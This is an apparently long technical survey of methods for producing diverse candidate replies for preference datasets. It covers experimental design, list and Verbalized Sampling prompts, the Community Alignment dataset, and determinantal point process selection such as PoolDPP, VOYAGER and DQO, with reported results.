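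Researchers who run discrete choice experiments have long had to select which options to compare. They ask people to choose between hypothetical options, such as jobs or medical treatments, that differ on several attributes. *Preferences for implementing training program among primary care physicians* describes a study with eight two-level attributes, which allow 256 programmes and 32,640 possible pairs. The researchers used 12 programmes, each paired with a systematically altered version.

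Such a selection is called a fractional factorial design, and it usually aims for two properties. Level balance means that each level of an attribute appears equally often. Orthogonality means that each combination of levels from any two attributes appears equally often, so that no two attributes vary together. Four replies are enough to achieve both with three two-level attributes:

| Reply | Outlook | Advice | Tone |
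|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Religious | Seek company | Direct |
| 2 | Religious | Spend time alone | Gentle |
| 3 | Secular | Seek company | Gentle |
| 4 | Secular | Spend time alone | Direct |

Each level of outlook, advice and tone appears twice, and each combination of levels from any two of these attributes appears once. If the attributes' effects simply add up, a developer with enough labels can estimate all three effects from this set.

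The design can mislead if the effect of one attribute depends on another. Suppose readers don't care about tone, but like religious replies that suggest company and secular ones that suggest time alone. They would favour replies 1 and 4, which are the two direct ones, and the developer would wrongly conclude that they like directness. *Understanding preferences for HIV care and treatment in Zambia* notes that its own design can't show whether attributes interact in this way. Here, the developer can fix the problem by giving half the readers a second set with the tones swapped. The two sets together contain all eight combinations, and readers with these tastes would favour the gentle replies in the second set.

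Huber and Zwerina (1996) showed that if researchers already have a reasonable idea of people's preferences, they can learn more per choice by making the options similarly attractive, even if this makes the design less orthogonal. Some combinations of attributes may also be impossible, such as a secular reply that recommends prayer. *New algorithms for generating balanced efficient stated preference designs* lists this among the reasons researchers moved from strict orthogonality to efficiency criteria such as D-optimality.

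Written replies are also harder to control than the attributes of a hypothetical job. A model told to write a direct religious reply might also make it longer, so that length varies with outlook even though the plan is orthogonal. The developer has to check that the finished replies express the intended stances and don't differ in ways nobody requested.

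## Asking the model for a varied set

A developer who doesn't know which strata to use can let the model choose by asking it for several different replies at once. Zhang, Milli and colleagues did this with a short instruction, and their sets of four covered traditional values four times as often as independently sampled sets. The instruction takes almost no effort to use, but the developer gives up control over what the replies contain and no longer knows how likely each one was.

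### How one reply affects the next

A language model chooses each token in light of all the text before it. If it writes four replies in one answer, the second depends on the first, the third on the first two, and so on. With y1 to y4 for the replies and a bar for "given", the probability of the whole set is

P(y1) × P(y2 | y1) × P(y3 | y1, y2) × P(y4 | y1, y2, y3)

Under independent sampling, earlier replies don't affect the probability of later ones. Prompting the model for different replies is a form of negatively correlated sampling, because a secular first reply, for example, makes a second secular reply less likely.

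In the running example, suppose the developer asks for one reply and then for a different one. The first reply is religious 5% of the time, as usual. Suppose that when the first is secular, the second is religious 40% of the time (an invented figure). The pair then includes a religious reply 43% of the time, compared with 9.75% for two replies sampled independently.

The request achieves this gain mainly by making religious replies more common, and the negative correlation adds little. The second reply is religious about 38% of the time overall, and two independent replies with probabilities of 5% and 38% would already give a coverage of 41%. Because the request changes how common religious replies are, it can exceed the 10% limit for pairs in which each candidate keeps the model's marginal distribution.

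### Three ways to ask

With a list prompt, you ask for several responses in one answer, such as five jokes about coffee. With a multi-turn prompt, you ask for one joke, then for another, and so on. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025; ICML 2026) proposed a third way, which is to ask for five jokes together with the probability of each.

With a multi-turn prompt, the first reply is an ordinary one because the request for more comes after it. A list prompt can change even the first reply. It produces the whole list in one call to the model, while a multi-turn prompt needs one call per reply.

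The Verbalized Sampling prompt tells the model to sample at random, either from the full distribution of responses or only from its tails, where each response has a stated probability below a threshold such as 10%. In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, lowering the threshold made the responses more varied.

The method is based on the idea that training has taught models to give the most typical answer to any request. A model asked for one joke therefore gives the best-known joke, while a model asked for a distribution of jokes should give something like the range it saw in its initial training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested this by asking Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities. Averaged over ten trials, its stated probabilities closely matched how often each state appears in a public collection of training text.

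They tested the method on models from the GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5, Claude, Llama and Qwen families, and on two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek R1. The tasks included creative writing (continuing poems, writing stories and telling jokes), simulated conversations, questions with many valid answers and generating training data. Each method produced 30 responses to each of 100 prompts per task. The list method and Verbalized Sampling produced five responses per call.

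The table shows the average diversity scores. A score is 100 minus the average similarity of the responses' embeddings, as a percentage.

| Method | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response per request | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| One per request, after step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 | 23.2 | 39.9 |
| Multi-turn | 14.9 | 26.0 | 57.6 |
| List | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Verbalized Sampling | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
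| Verbalized Sampling with step-by-step reasoning | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 |

The paper's main result is that Verbalized Sampling increases diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 compared with asking for one response at a time. Compared with asking for a plain list, the gain is 20% for poems, 17% for stories and 6% for jokes.

Human ratings showed a similar pattern. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), people rated pairs of jokes 1.83 when the model wrote one at a time, 2.93 when it wrote a list and 3.01 with Verbalized Sampling. For stories, the ratings were almost the same whether the model wrote one at a time (2.74) or a list (2.76), but rose to 3.06 with Verbalized Sampling.

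Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity from Verbalized Sampling as smaller ones. Both the list and the basic version of Verbalized Sampling lowered writing quality somewhat, but less in larger models.

The method also recovered variety lost after training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues compared successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on the poem task. The base model scored 45.4 for diversity. After DPO, the model scored 10.8 with single requests and about 30 with Verbalized Sampling, so much of the missing variety was still in the model.

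In one test, a model tried to persuade another model to donate to a children's charity. The second model played people who had taken part in real conversations of this kind, based on descriptions of them. With Verbalized Sampling, the simulated donations were closer to what those people had given. GPT-4.1 did about as well as a smaller model trained on the real conversations, though GPT-4.1's language was still more complex than people's.

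### Whether the probabilities help

Two papers from 2026 found that a plain list often does as well or better. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 8B and GPT-4o for up to 1,000 answers to each question. They tried two wordings, their own and the original from Verbalized Sampling, each with and without a request for probabilities. The table shows the results for 50 answers. For questions with a fixed list of correct answers, such as countries in North America, the score is the share of those answers that appeared. For open-ended questions, it is the total quality of the distinct answers, as a percentage of the maximum possible.

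| Wording | Probabilities requested | Fixed answers, Llama | Fixed answers, GPT-4o | Open-ended, Llama | Open-ended, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | No | 88.6 | 89.8 | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| Their own | Yes | 89.8 | 84.3 | 9.2 | 8.7 |
| Original | No | 72.0 | 68.1 | 8.9 | 7.3 |
| Original | Yes | 79.2 | 68.6 | 9.1 | 7.3 |

Asking for probabilities helped in some cases and hurt in others. On the questions with fixed answers, wording mattered more, with differences of 11 to 22 points. A developer would therefore do better to try several wordings of a list prompt than to assume that asking for probabilities will help.

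*Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on chat, creative writing and image descriptions. A list prompt often produced more diversity than all the other existing methods tested, including Verbalized Sampling. Geng, Zhang and colleagues suggest that their result differs from the original because they tuned the number of responses per list and generated up to 512 responses per prompt instead of a few dozen.

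Verbalized Sampling also doesn't recover all the variety that training removed. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) describes restoring variety by resetting some of a trained model's layers to their state before that training. When the researchers used the Verbalized Sampling prompt with both the altered and the unaltered models, the altered ones still gave the most diverse answers in all three model families tested.

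### Leaving the choice to dice

Asking the model for a list of replies produces variety within the list, but separate lists from the same prompt can be very similar. Every list about grief, for example, might offer the same four outlooks. This is a problem if different readers should see different sets, but not if the developer needs only one set of four replies per prompt.

Geng and colleagues' own method, Gacha Decoding, gets around this with random numbers from outside the model. For a reply about grief, it might work as follows:

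1. The model names the decisions that will shape the reply, such as its outlook, its advice and its tone.
2. For the first decision, the model lists several options, and software picks one at random.
3. The model lists options for the next decision in light of those already made, and software picks again. This continues until every decision is made.
4. The model proposes several complete plans, software picks one, and the model writes the reply.

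Earlier choices can lead the model to suggest options that would not have appeared in a general list. For instance, once the software has picked a religious outlook, the model might offer a reading, a prayer or a talk with a priest.

Models choose unevenly from their own lists, so a developer who asks for ten outlooks and needs four should have software pick the four at random. When Geng and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.8 make the random choices itself instead of using external randomness, it favoured options near the middle of each list. The diversity of its chat replies, measured roughly as the number of distinct replies, fell from 10.6 to 5.3.

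In chat with Claude Opus 4.8, about 55 replies from Gacha Decoding were as diverse as 256 from list prompts, and about 12 were as diverse as 256 from Verbalized Sampling. Geng and colleagues measured chat diversity with embeddings, so these figures don't measure how many values the replies covered. Gacha Decoding also takes many more calls per reply than a list prompt.

### One instruction about values

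In the most direct test for preference data, Zhang, Milli and colleagues told each model to "generate four responses that represent diverse values" and to mark where each one began. The instruction didn't name any values. Averaged across models, coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and coverage of survival values from 30% to 53%.

If 60% of sets of four include a traditional reply, at least 15% of all replies must be traditional. Under independent sampling, the share was about 4%, assuming it was similar across prompts. As in the example with the pair, the instruction must have worked largely by making traditional replies more common.

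If religious replies in the running example became this common, 600 of 1,000 sets would include one. With half of users picking a religious reply whenever they saw one, about 300 labels would record that choice, instead of 93.

The improvement can vary between models. When given "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", GPT-4o asked what was on the user's mind in all four of its independent replies. With the instruction, two of its replies defended taking a break, one offered to talk through the task, and one suggested working on it for just five minutes. With the same instruction, all four of Qwen2.5-72B's replies still encouraged the user to take a break and chat.

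### Training on the resulting sets

To find out whether better coverage leads to better learning, Zhang, Milli and colleagues built three versions of PRISM, the dataset of conversations about values. All three used the opening prompts of its conversations, with 5,463 for training and 608 for testing. They differed in where the four or so candidate replies came from:

- **One model:** independent replies from Llama 3.3 70B.
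- **21 models:** PRISM's original replies, also sampled independently.
- **Prompted set:** replies that Llama 3.3 70B wrote together after the instruction about diverse values.

GPT-4o then labelled the data as if it were an annotator who cared about only one value. It compared the replies in pairs, and the reply that best expressed that value overall became the preferred one. The researchers repeated this for traditional, secular-rational, survival and self-expression values.

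They used the labels to adapt two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, in four ways. The simplest was prompt steering, which puts ten example prompts and their preferred replies in the model's instructions. The second was supervised training on the preferred replies. The other two trained the supervised model further, one with DPO and one with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several replies and learns from how each scores relative to the others.

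Finally, GPT-4o compared each adapted model's replies with the original model's and picked the reply that better expressed the target value. A win rate of 50% means training made no difference. The table shows the win rates after DPO, with the 8B model first and the 70B model second.

| Target value | One model | 21 models | Prompted set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49%, 50% | 56%, 53% | 81%, 82% |
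| Secular-rational | 53%, 51% | 53%, 52% | 70%, 64% |
| Survival | 51%, 58% | 62%, 60% | 81%, 85% |
| Self-expression | 68%, 59% | 63%, 62% | 96%, 87% |

The prompted set helped even with secular-rational and self-expression values, which the models already favoured. An annotator who wants a secular reply still needs a traditional one to reject; otherwise the label is arbitrary.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues write in summary that fine-tuning raised the models' win rates from near chance to around 70–90%. That fits three of the four values reasonably well. For secular-rational values, win rates across the three kinds of training were only 55–70%, perhaps because the original models were already so secular that they had less room to improve.

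Prompt steering gained less on three of the values. With examples from the prompted set, it worked well for self-expression (77% and 86%) but barely moved the models towards survival values (43% and 53%). The 43% result, from the 8B model, was the only one of the 32 combinations of value, method and model in which one prompted model failed to beat independent draws from 21 models. With examples from the 21-model data, the 8B model reached 49% on survival values.

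The comparison is less even for GRPO, where the researchers often had to use a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model when training on independently sampled replies. With a weaker penalty, some models collapsed into refusals or answered "no" to almost everything. A stronger penalty limits how far a model can shift towards the target value, so it may explain part of the gap. But in the four cases where the one-model data and the prompted set had the same penalty, the prompted set still raised the win rate by 6 to 32 percentage points.

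### One judge in two roles

GPT-4o both labelled the data and scored the results. This would be a serious flaw in a study of whether models had learned what people want, but Zhang, Milli and colleagues were testing only whether a model can learn an annotator's definite preference from these candidates.

Using the same judge to compare candidates and score the results makes it easier to tell why a model failed to learn. On 120 hand-labelled comparisons, the judge was about 86% accurate for traditional and secular-rational values and 78% for survival and self-expression values. If people had scored the results, a low win rate could have meant that they disagreed with the judge about what counts as traditional. With one judge in both roles, a failure to learn suggests a problem with the candidates or the training method. The same methods succeeded with the prompted set, so the candidates are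 the more likely cause.

The success is harder to interpret. Real annotators care about accuracy, tone and length as well as values, so their choices would give a weaker signal about any one value. The win rates also measure only the target value, so a model could win with a reply that most people would find worse.

The judge may also have rewarded superficial signs of a value. When the researchers used examples from the prompted set to steer the 8B model towards secular-rational values, it began an answer about organic food with "From a critical and nuanced perspective" and later described itself as a critical thinker. Such phrases could raise the score from a judge scoring for reason and evidence, even if the advice were the same. Asking a model for diverse responses can exaggerate the contrast between them in this way.

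Zhang, Milli and colleagues acknowledge that their positive result is weaker than their negative one, because success on two dimensions doesn't show that the prompt helps with other preferences. They expect the best evidence to come from people who use the dataset they later collected.

### The Community Alignment dataset

The dataset, called Community Alignment, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. PRISM has 27,172 comparisons by 1,500 people, and only 1% are in languages other than English.

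Each conversation ran for two to four turns, and at each turn the annotator chose one of four replies from Llama 3.3 70B. In the first turn, the model wrote three replies together after being told to represent diverse values, and the fourth was its default reply. In later turns, it wrote all four together and was told to avoid openings such as "From Y perspective" and to write replies that made sense on their own.

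The default reply lets researchers see how often people prefer something other than what the model would normally write. However, the instruction for the default asked for a short reply, and the instruction for the other three replies didn't. If the default was usually shorter, some people may have chosen or rejected it for its length.

Annotators wrote some of the opening prompts after being asked to talk about something that mattered to them or reflected their values. The researchers supplied the rest. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same replies, which makes it possible to see how people disagree. The typical annotator made 67 comparisons, so researchers can check whether someone's choices follow a pattern. Annotators explained their choice in 44% of comparisons, which can help show whether they were reacting to a value or to something else.

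The annotators don't represent their countries' populations. They had to know some English because the instructions were in English. People with higher education were heavily over-represented, and in the United States, 77% had finished a degree or gone on to graduate study. The researchers also selected a group of 2,215 people that roughly matches target proportions for age, gender and ethnicity, but they couldn't balance it for education.

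Agarwal and colleagues compared PLURAL, their dataset based on survey answers, with Community Alignment. They trained models on Community Alignment's data from India and Brazil, keeping only conversations that began with the annotators' own prompts, since these were more likely to involve values. That left 53,988 examples for India and 32,648 for Brazil, versus about 18,000 per country from PLURAL. They did not use PRISM because it had too little variety in values and too few people from outside Western countries.

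### Unknown probabilities

As with equal allocation, a simple average over a prompted set can give rare replies too much weight, but here the developer doesn't know by how much.

In principle, the developer could weight each reply by its probability in ordinary use divided by its probability in the list. But companies often reveal little about their models' probabilities, and even with full access, the weights would be so uneven that a few replies would dominate the average. For example, if each token in a 200-token reply were 10% more likely in the list than in ordinary use, the whole reply would be about 190 million times as likely in the list.

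The probabilities that a model gives in Verbalized Sampling may not describe its usual output, even when they are accurate. In the test with US states, they matched how often each state appears in a collection of text, but models kept naming California and Texas when asked directly.

It is more practical to sort the replies by stance and weight each stance by its usual share, as in stratified sampling. This works only for stances that someone has already identified. It also assumes that readers would like, for example, a religious reply from the list as much as one the model wrote by itself. That may be untrue if asking for a list makes replies shorter or more extreme.

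### Order, quality and length

Liu, Xu and colleagues found that answers later in a list tended to be worse. They also compared three requests across 18 open-weight models, collecting 50 answers per question each time and scoring quality with a reward model. The table shows the averages when a model was picked at random for each question.

| Request | Distinct answers out of 50 | Quality |
|---|---|---|
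| One answer | 13.7 | 4.9 |
| Two different answers | 18.3 | 4.5 |
| All possible answers | 27.8 | 3.7 |

On a second set of questions, models wrote answers about two-thirds shorter when listing them all together than when giving them one at a time.

This can bias what a developer learns. If the religious reply usually comes last and is shorter and less carefully written, readers might reject it for its quality rather than its outlook. Showing the replies in random order would stop readers from favouring whichever reply came first on the screen, but the religious reply would still be the weakest.

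One way to avoid this is to ask the model for a list of outlooks and then have it write each reply in a separate call. The list still provides the variety, and every reply gets the same amount of room.

Short lists cause fewer problems. Zhang, Yu and colleagues also saw quality fall when they asked for too many responses at once, and settled on five for creative writing. Asking for four replies to an everyday question should usually work. Geng and colleagues found that lists worked well for chat but less well for long pieces such as stories, where fewer complete responses fit in one answer.

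### What the model counts as different

When a prompt asks for diverse values, the model decides which values are relevant. In tests by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 40% of the sets generated with this instruction had no traditional reply and 47% had no survival-oriented one. Some of these sets may have varied in other worthwhile ways, such as whether the replies advised confronting a problem or waiting. Others, like Qwen's replies about procrastination, gave the same advice in different words.

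A developer can narrow the request by naming a dimension on which the replies should differ, as Zhang, Milli and colleagues did when preparing the replies for their survey of 15,000 people. This gives the developer more control but has the same main weakness as stratification.

The general instruction can bring out differences that nobody planned for, but only those the model associates with the topic. If it doesn't associate grief with religion, a request for four diverse replies might produce advice to rest, talk to friends, keep busy or see a therapist. A reader who wanted a prayer would still have to choose among four secular replies. The developer would also be less likely to notice the gap, because the set would look varied.

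## Determinantal point processes

A developer can have a model write many replies and then pick a few that differ, instead of asking the model for variety. A determinantal point process (DPP) picks the set at random, with higher probability for sets whose members are unlike one another. Physicists introduced DPPs in the 1970s to describe particles that are rarely found close together. Machine-learning researchers later used them to recommend products and summarise text.

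### Probabilities from a determinant

The kernel, L, is a matrix with a row and a column for each reply in the candidate pool. If all the replies are equally good, each entry is the similarity between two replies, and each reply has a similarity of 1 with itself. To score a set S, you keep only the rows and columns for the replies in S and take the determinant of what remains:

P(S) is proportional to det(L_S)

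For two replies with similarity s, the determinant is 1 × 1 − s × s, or 1 − s². A pair with a similarity of 0.9 therefore has a determinant of 0.19, and a pair with a similarity of 0.1 has a determinant of 0.99. The second pair is about five times as likely to be chosen.

An ordinary DPP can produce sets of any size. A developer who needs exactly k replies uses a k-DPP, which gives probability only to sets of that size. Each set's probability is its determinant divided by the sum of the determinants of all sets of size k.

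Suppose a pool of three replies about grief has two secular replies with a similarity of 0.9 and one religious reply with a similarity of 0.1 to each. The secular pair scores 0.19 and the two mixed pairs score 0.99 each, for a total of 2.17. A k-DPP that picks two replies includes the religious one 91% of the time, compared with 67% if all three pairs were equally likely.

A pool of 100 replies contains about 3.9 million sets of four, but the software doesn't need to list them, because it can compute the sum of their determinants from the kernel's eigenvalues. It uses these eigenvalues to pick four directions at random, then picks replies one at a time, favouring those that point along the chosen directions. After each pick, it removes the chosen reply's direction, which makes similar replies less likely to be picked.

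### Quality and volume

The kernel can also take account of how good each reply is. If κ(x) is the quality of reply x, the usual entry for replies x and y is

L(x, y) = √κ(x) × similarity(x, y) × √κ(y)

The determinant is then the product of the replies' qualities multiplied by the determinant of their similarities. If the religious reply has a quality of 0.3 and the others have a quality of 1, a mixed pair scores 0.3 × 0.99 = 0.297. This is still higher than the secular pair's 0.19, but the religious reply now appears in 76% of pairs instead of 91%. If its quality were below about 0.19, the near-duplicate secular pair would be more likely than either mixed pair.

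Some kernels multiply by the full quality scores instead of their square roots, so each score is squared in the determinant. The mixed pair would then score 0.3² × 0.99, or about 0.09, and the near-duplicates would score higher. A developer has to know which convention the software uses before choosing a quality scale.

The determinant can be understood geometrically. Each reply's embedding is an arrow of length 1, and the similarity of two replies is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. Multiplying each arrow by the square root of the reply's quality gives better replies longer arrows. Two arrows span a parallelogram, three span a slanted box, and the determinant is the square of the area or volume. It is large when the arrows are long and point in different directions, and close to zero when they nearly coincide.

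Volume depends on the whole set, not just on pairs. If a third reply's arrow is a mixture of the first two, all three lie in a plane and the volume is zero, even though no two replies are alike. For example, the arrow for a reply that mentions both prayer and the passing of time might be a mixture of the arrows for a purely religious reply and a purely secular one. The k-DPP would then never select all three together, although many readers might like the mixed reply best.

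### Choosing from a pool

A language model can write too many texts for anyone to build a kernel over all of them. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) gets around this with a method called PoolDPP, which has three steps:

1. The model writes N texts independently.
2. The software computes an embedding and a quality score for each text.
3. It either draws a set at random from the k-DPP over the pool, or builds one greedily.

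The quality score is p^(1/T), where p is the model's probability for the whole text and T is a "global temperature". If one text is 100 times as likely as another, a T of 2 reduces that ratio to 10 and a T of 0.5 raises it to 10,000. Ordinary temperature adjusts each token separately, so it can't do this exactly.

Before drawing at random, the software divides each text's quality score by its probability of entering the pool. Otherwise the draw would favor likely texts twice, because they appear in the pool more often and also have higher quality scores. If the model generates the pool at a temperature of 1 and T is also 1, the score and the probability cancel, and every text has the same weight.

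The greedy version doesn't need this correction. It starts with the highest-quality text and keeps adding whichever text increases the volume most. For a set of four, the result has a determinant at least 1/576 as large as that of the best set in the pool. This is a weak guarantee, but finding the best set exactly is impractical for large pools. Greedy selection always returns the same set from a given pool. Between repeated random draws, 20 to 60% of the texts differed, so random draws are more useful if different readers should see different sets.

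Choosing ten of 400 short texts took at most 0.14 seconds with either version, compared with about 20 seconds to write the texts on one processor and 0.2 seconds to embed them.

Using a reply's probability as its quality score tends to favour short replies, because every additional token lowers the probability. A developer could use a reward model's score instead, but a reward model trained on comparisons without religious replies might score such replies poorly for no good reason. Giving the same score to every reply that passes a basic quality check avoids both problems.

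### How large the pool must be

PoolDPP approximates an ideal k-DPP over every text that the model could write. The random version comes with a proof of how close it gets. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ideal distribution of sets and PoolDPP's own is at most

K²ρ / (N − K + 1)

where K is the number of texts chosen and N is the size of the pool. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/N, so doubling a large pool roughly halves it. The number ρ measures how far the texts in the ideal sets differ from the texts the model usually writes. It is 1 if they have the same distribution and grows as they diverge.

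In the running example, choosing four replies from a pool of 100 gives a bound of 0.16 when ρ is 1. If half the replies in the ideal sets are religious but the model writes religious comfort only 5% of the time, ρ is at least 0.5²/0.05 + 0.5²/0.95, or about 5.3, and the developer needs a pool of just over 500 for the same bound. If the model wrote religious comfort once in a thousand replies, the pool would have to hold about 24,000.

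Nobody can calculate ρ over all possible texts, so the researchers estimated it from the texts in their pools. With T at 1, reaching a bound of 0.1 took 43 texts for database queries, 149 for open-ended writing and 3,492 for mathematics. Raising T to 1.05 for mathematics increased the number of texts needed to about 941,000. These figures can be too low, because the pools left out nearly all the possible texts for writing and mathematics.

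The guarantee doesn't cover greedy selection. It is also only about the ideal the kernel defines, so PoolDPP could match that ideal closely and still leave out the values a developer cares about.

### Test results

The researchers tested PoolDPP mainly on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small model from Google. For open-ended writing, they chose ten continuations from pools of 400 for each of 50 passages of web text. They compared PoolDPP with independent sampling and with K-means clustering, taking the most probable text from each cluster.

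The table compares settings with similar quality. Quality is the average log-probability of the chosen texts, and diversity is the logarithm of the determinant of their similarity matrix. Higher is better for both. The last column shows diversity measured with an embedding model that was not used to select the texts.

| Method | Quality | Diversity | Diversity, other embedding model |
|---|---|---|---|
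| Independent sampling | −39.6 | −8.4 | −8.3 |
| K-means | −39.8 | −4.7 | −5.5 |
| PoolDPP, random | −37.5 | −5.5 | −6.5 |
| PoolDPP, greedy | −39.7 | −2.3 | −3.8 |

The greedy version tries to maximise this determinant, which partly explains its lead, but it also leads in the last column. The random version was usually no better than clustering on this task. Asking another language model to pick ten varied texts from 40 did worse than clustering on both quality and diversity.

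The test closest to coverage of values used ambiguous database requests. For example, "Show me employees with managers in the NYC office" could mean that the managers work in New York or that the employees do. For each of 100 requests with two or three valid readings, the researchers chose three database queries from a pool of 200. The table gives the share of valid readings that the three queries covered and the share of queries that matched any valid reading. Each method is shown at the setting where it covered the most readings.

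| Method | Readings covered | Queries that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 23.3% | 39.4% |
| K-means | 24.0% | 36.4% |
| PoolDPP, random | 24.4% | 37.5% |
| PoolDPP, greedy | 25.1% | 32.2% |

The gains are small, and those over K-means could be due to chance. The pools were a bigger problem, since they contained only about 38 to 39% of the valid readings. Every method recovered a little over half of those in its pools.

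The researchers chose ten solutions to each school mathematics problem from a pool of 100. The ten included at least one correct solution for 92.5% of problems with independent sampling and 91.5% with either version of PoolDPP. Greedy selection lowered the share of correct solutions from 68% to 50%, because wrong solutions are often unusual. On a harder set of problems, however, greedy selection raised the share of problems with at least one correct solution from 73.5% to 77.7%.

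### What the kernel counts as different

In the running example, a pool of 100 replies contains at least one religious reply 99.4% of the time (1 − 0.95^100). Whether a reader sees one depends on the kernel.

Suppose the pool holds 95 secular replies and 5 that offer religious comfort, all of equal quality. Four replies chosen uniformly at random would include at least one religious reply 18.8% of the time. The table shows how often a k-DPP would do so with each of three invented kernels.

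| Similarity within a stance | Similarity between stances | Coverage of religious comfort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 24% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 47% |
| 0.95 | 0 | 78% |

The first row resembles a general-purpose embedding, which hardly separates the two stances, so the k-DPP barely improves on uniform choice. Even in the second row, the k-DPP selects no response offering religious comfort more than half the time, because there are so many all-secular sets that their small individual probabilities add up to more than half.

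Greedy selection would cover both stances with all three kernels, since the reply least similar to a secular first pick is always a religious one. But real pools are more varied. Suppose that with the first kernel, the pool also contained three secular replies, one in bullet points, one in verse and one in Spanish, each with a similarity of only 0.6 to everything else. After an ordinary secular reply, greedy selection would pick these three, and the reader would see four secular replies.

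Something like this happened in the mathematics tests. For a problem about walking dogs, PoolDPP's ten solutions included one with bullet points, one in heavy mathematical notation, one in Russian and an empty template. In open-ended writing, the responses varied mostly in topic. For a passage about a dispute between the Rolling Stones and their former manager, independent samples mostly continued the dispute, while PoolDPP's moved on to concert venues, a live album and the band's early career.

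The researchers tested what their embeddings responded to by editing solutions. Some edits changed the final answer or the arithmetic operations, and others changed only wording and layout, such as replacing "So" with "Therefore". With the embedding model from the mathematics tests, changing the answer moved the embedding further than a superficial edit in only 5% of comparisons, and changing arithmetic operations did so in 35%. When the researchers instructed the model to represent the answer and the arithmetic and to ignore wording, these figures rose to 15% and 84%.

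The kernel worked far better when the researchers added each solution's final answer to its embedding. Greedy selection then included a correct solution for 97.5% of problems, compared with 92.5% for independent sampling and a maximum of 98.7%, the share of problems whose pools contained a correct solution. The researchers point out that this kernel encodes the property that the test measures, so it isn't a general method.

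For preference data, ratings of the values in each reply could play the part of the final answer. A judge, human or automated, would rate every reply in the pool on several scales, such as how religious it is and how strongly it recommends company. The developer could then define similarity as

exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where d is the distance between two replies' ratings and σ sets how quickly similarity falls. With scales from 0 to 1 and a σ of 0.5, two replies that differ by 0.1 on one scale have a similarity of 0.98, and two at opposite ends have a similarity of 0.14. Bullet points and Spanish would make no difference unless they changed the ratings.

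This formula suits ratings better than cosine similarity does. With cosine similarity, a developer with two scales could never choose a set of four replies, because arrows with only two coordinates all lie in a plane and any three of them span zero volume. Cosine similarity also ignores length, so a reply rated 0.2 on both scales would count as identical to one rated 0.9 on both.

Like strata, a kernel built on ratings covers only the values that somebody thought of. It would also make the judge's mistakes matter more. If the judge wrongly rated one secular reply as religious, that reply would look unusual and the k-DPP would be more likely to select it. One compromise is to take a weighted average of the rating kernel and an embedding kernel, which still defines a valid DPP and can reflect some differences that no rating scale measures.

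### When the pool is too narrow

Amballa, Saidutta and colleagues (2025) show in *VOYAGER* how much a DPP's results depend on the pool it selects from. They used GPT-4o mini to generate sets of 500 texts and measured each set's Vendi score, roughly the number of distinct texts in it. One comparison method was to run the ordinary prompt ten times as often and use a k-DPP to select the set from the larger pool. Another was to ask first for a list of topics and then for a text on each.

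Their own method, VOYAGER, uses DPPs to change what the model writes:

1. The model writes a batch of ten texts.
2. The software accepts a text only if adding it to a small reference set increases the determinant by enough.
3. A k-DPP trims the reference set back to ten texts.
4. If the software rejected any texts, the model suggests changes to the prompt and rewrites it. Another DPP picks up to three of the new prompts for the next round.

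The table gives the Vendi scores for five of the six tasks.

| Task | Ordinary prompt | k-DPP on a larger pool | Topics first | VOYAGER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 4.6 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 15.0 |
| Poems | 3.0 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 7.3 |
| Film plots | 4.0 | 4.6 | 7.7 | 8.3 |
| Mathematics questions | 3.0 | 3.5 | 8.7 | 18.8 |
| Logic puzzles | 3.3 | 4.3 | 7.0 | 13.3 |

On these tasks, selection from a larger pool raised the score by only 3 to 28%. On the sixth task, which used single sentences about sport, it more than doubled the score, from 3.0 to 7.8. Picking four replies from 100 can also be much more selective than keeping one text in ten. Still, a simple list of topics did better than the k-DPP on every task, which suggests that a developer with a narrow pool should change the prompt before refining the selection.

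VOYAGER's DPPs do help. On the sport task, choosing prompts at random instead of with a DPP lowered the score from 14.3 to 11.9 and increased the number of model calls from 252 to 361. Using the method for preference data would take many model calls, though, because a developer would have to repeat the search for every prompt that readers see.

DPP selection can also add little when a uniform sample is already varied enough. In *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) predicted whether a model's answer was correct from how it had done on similar questions. They tried choosing the reference set of past questions with a k-DPP, expecting a more varied set to be more informative. It did only slightly better than uniform random choice, and they kept it mainly because they had already computed the embeddings. Their method looks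 up the 20 nearest past questions, so it may benefit as much from several similar questions as from a wide range.

### Training a model with determinants

A developer can also build the determinant into training so that the model's independent replies become more varied. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, call their version Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO). The model writes several replies to each prompt, usually four, and reinforcement learning maximises

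(sum of the replies' rewards) + α log det(L + I)

minus the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. L holds the similarities between the replies, and α sets how much diversity counts. The identity matrix I prevents the logarithm from plunging towards minus infinity when two replies are nearly the same. Each reply gets credit for diversity according to how much the determinant would shrink without it.

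In one test, the model gave 100 recommendations for a city to visit. Training on reward alone made it repeat the same city. Rewarding the average distance between replies produced mostly two cities, because two far-apart clusters are enough for a high average. Rewarding the determinant produced the widest range of cities, because repeating a city adds no volume.

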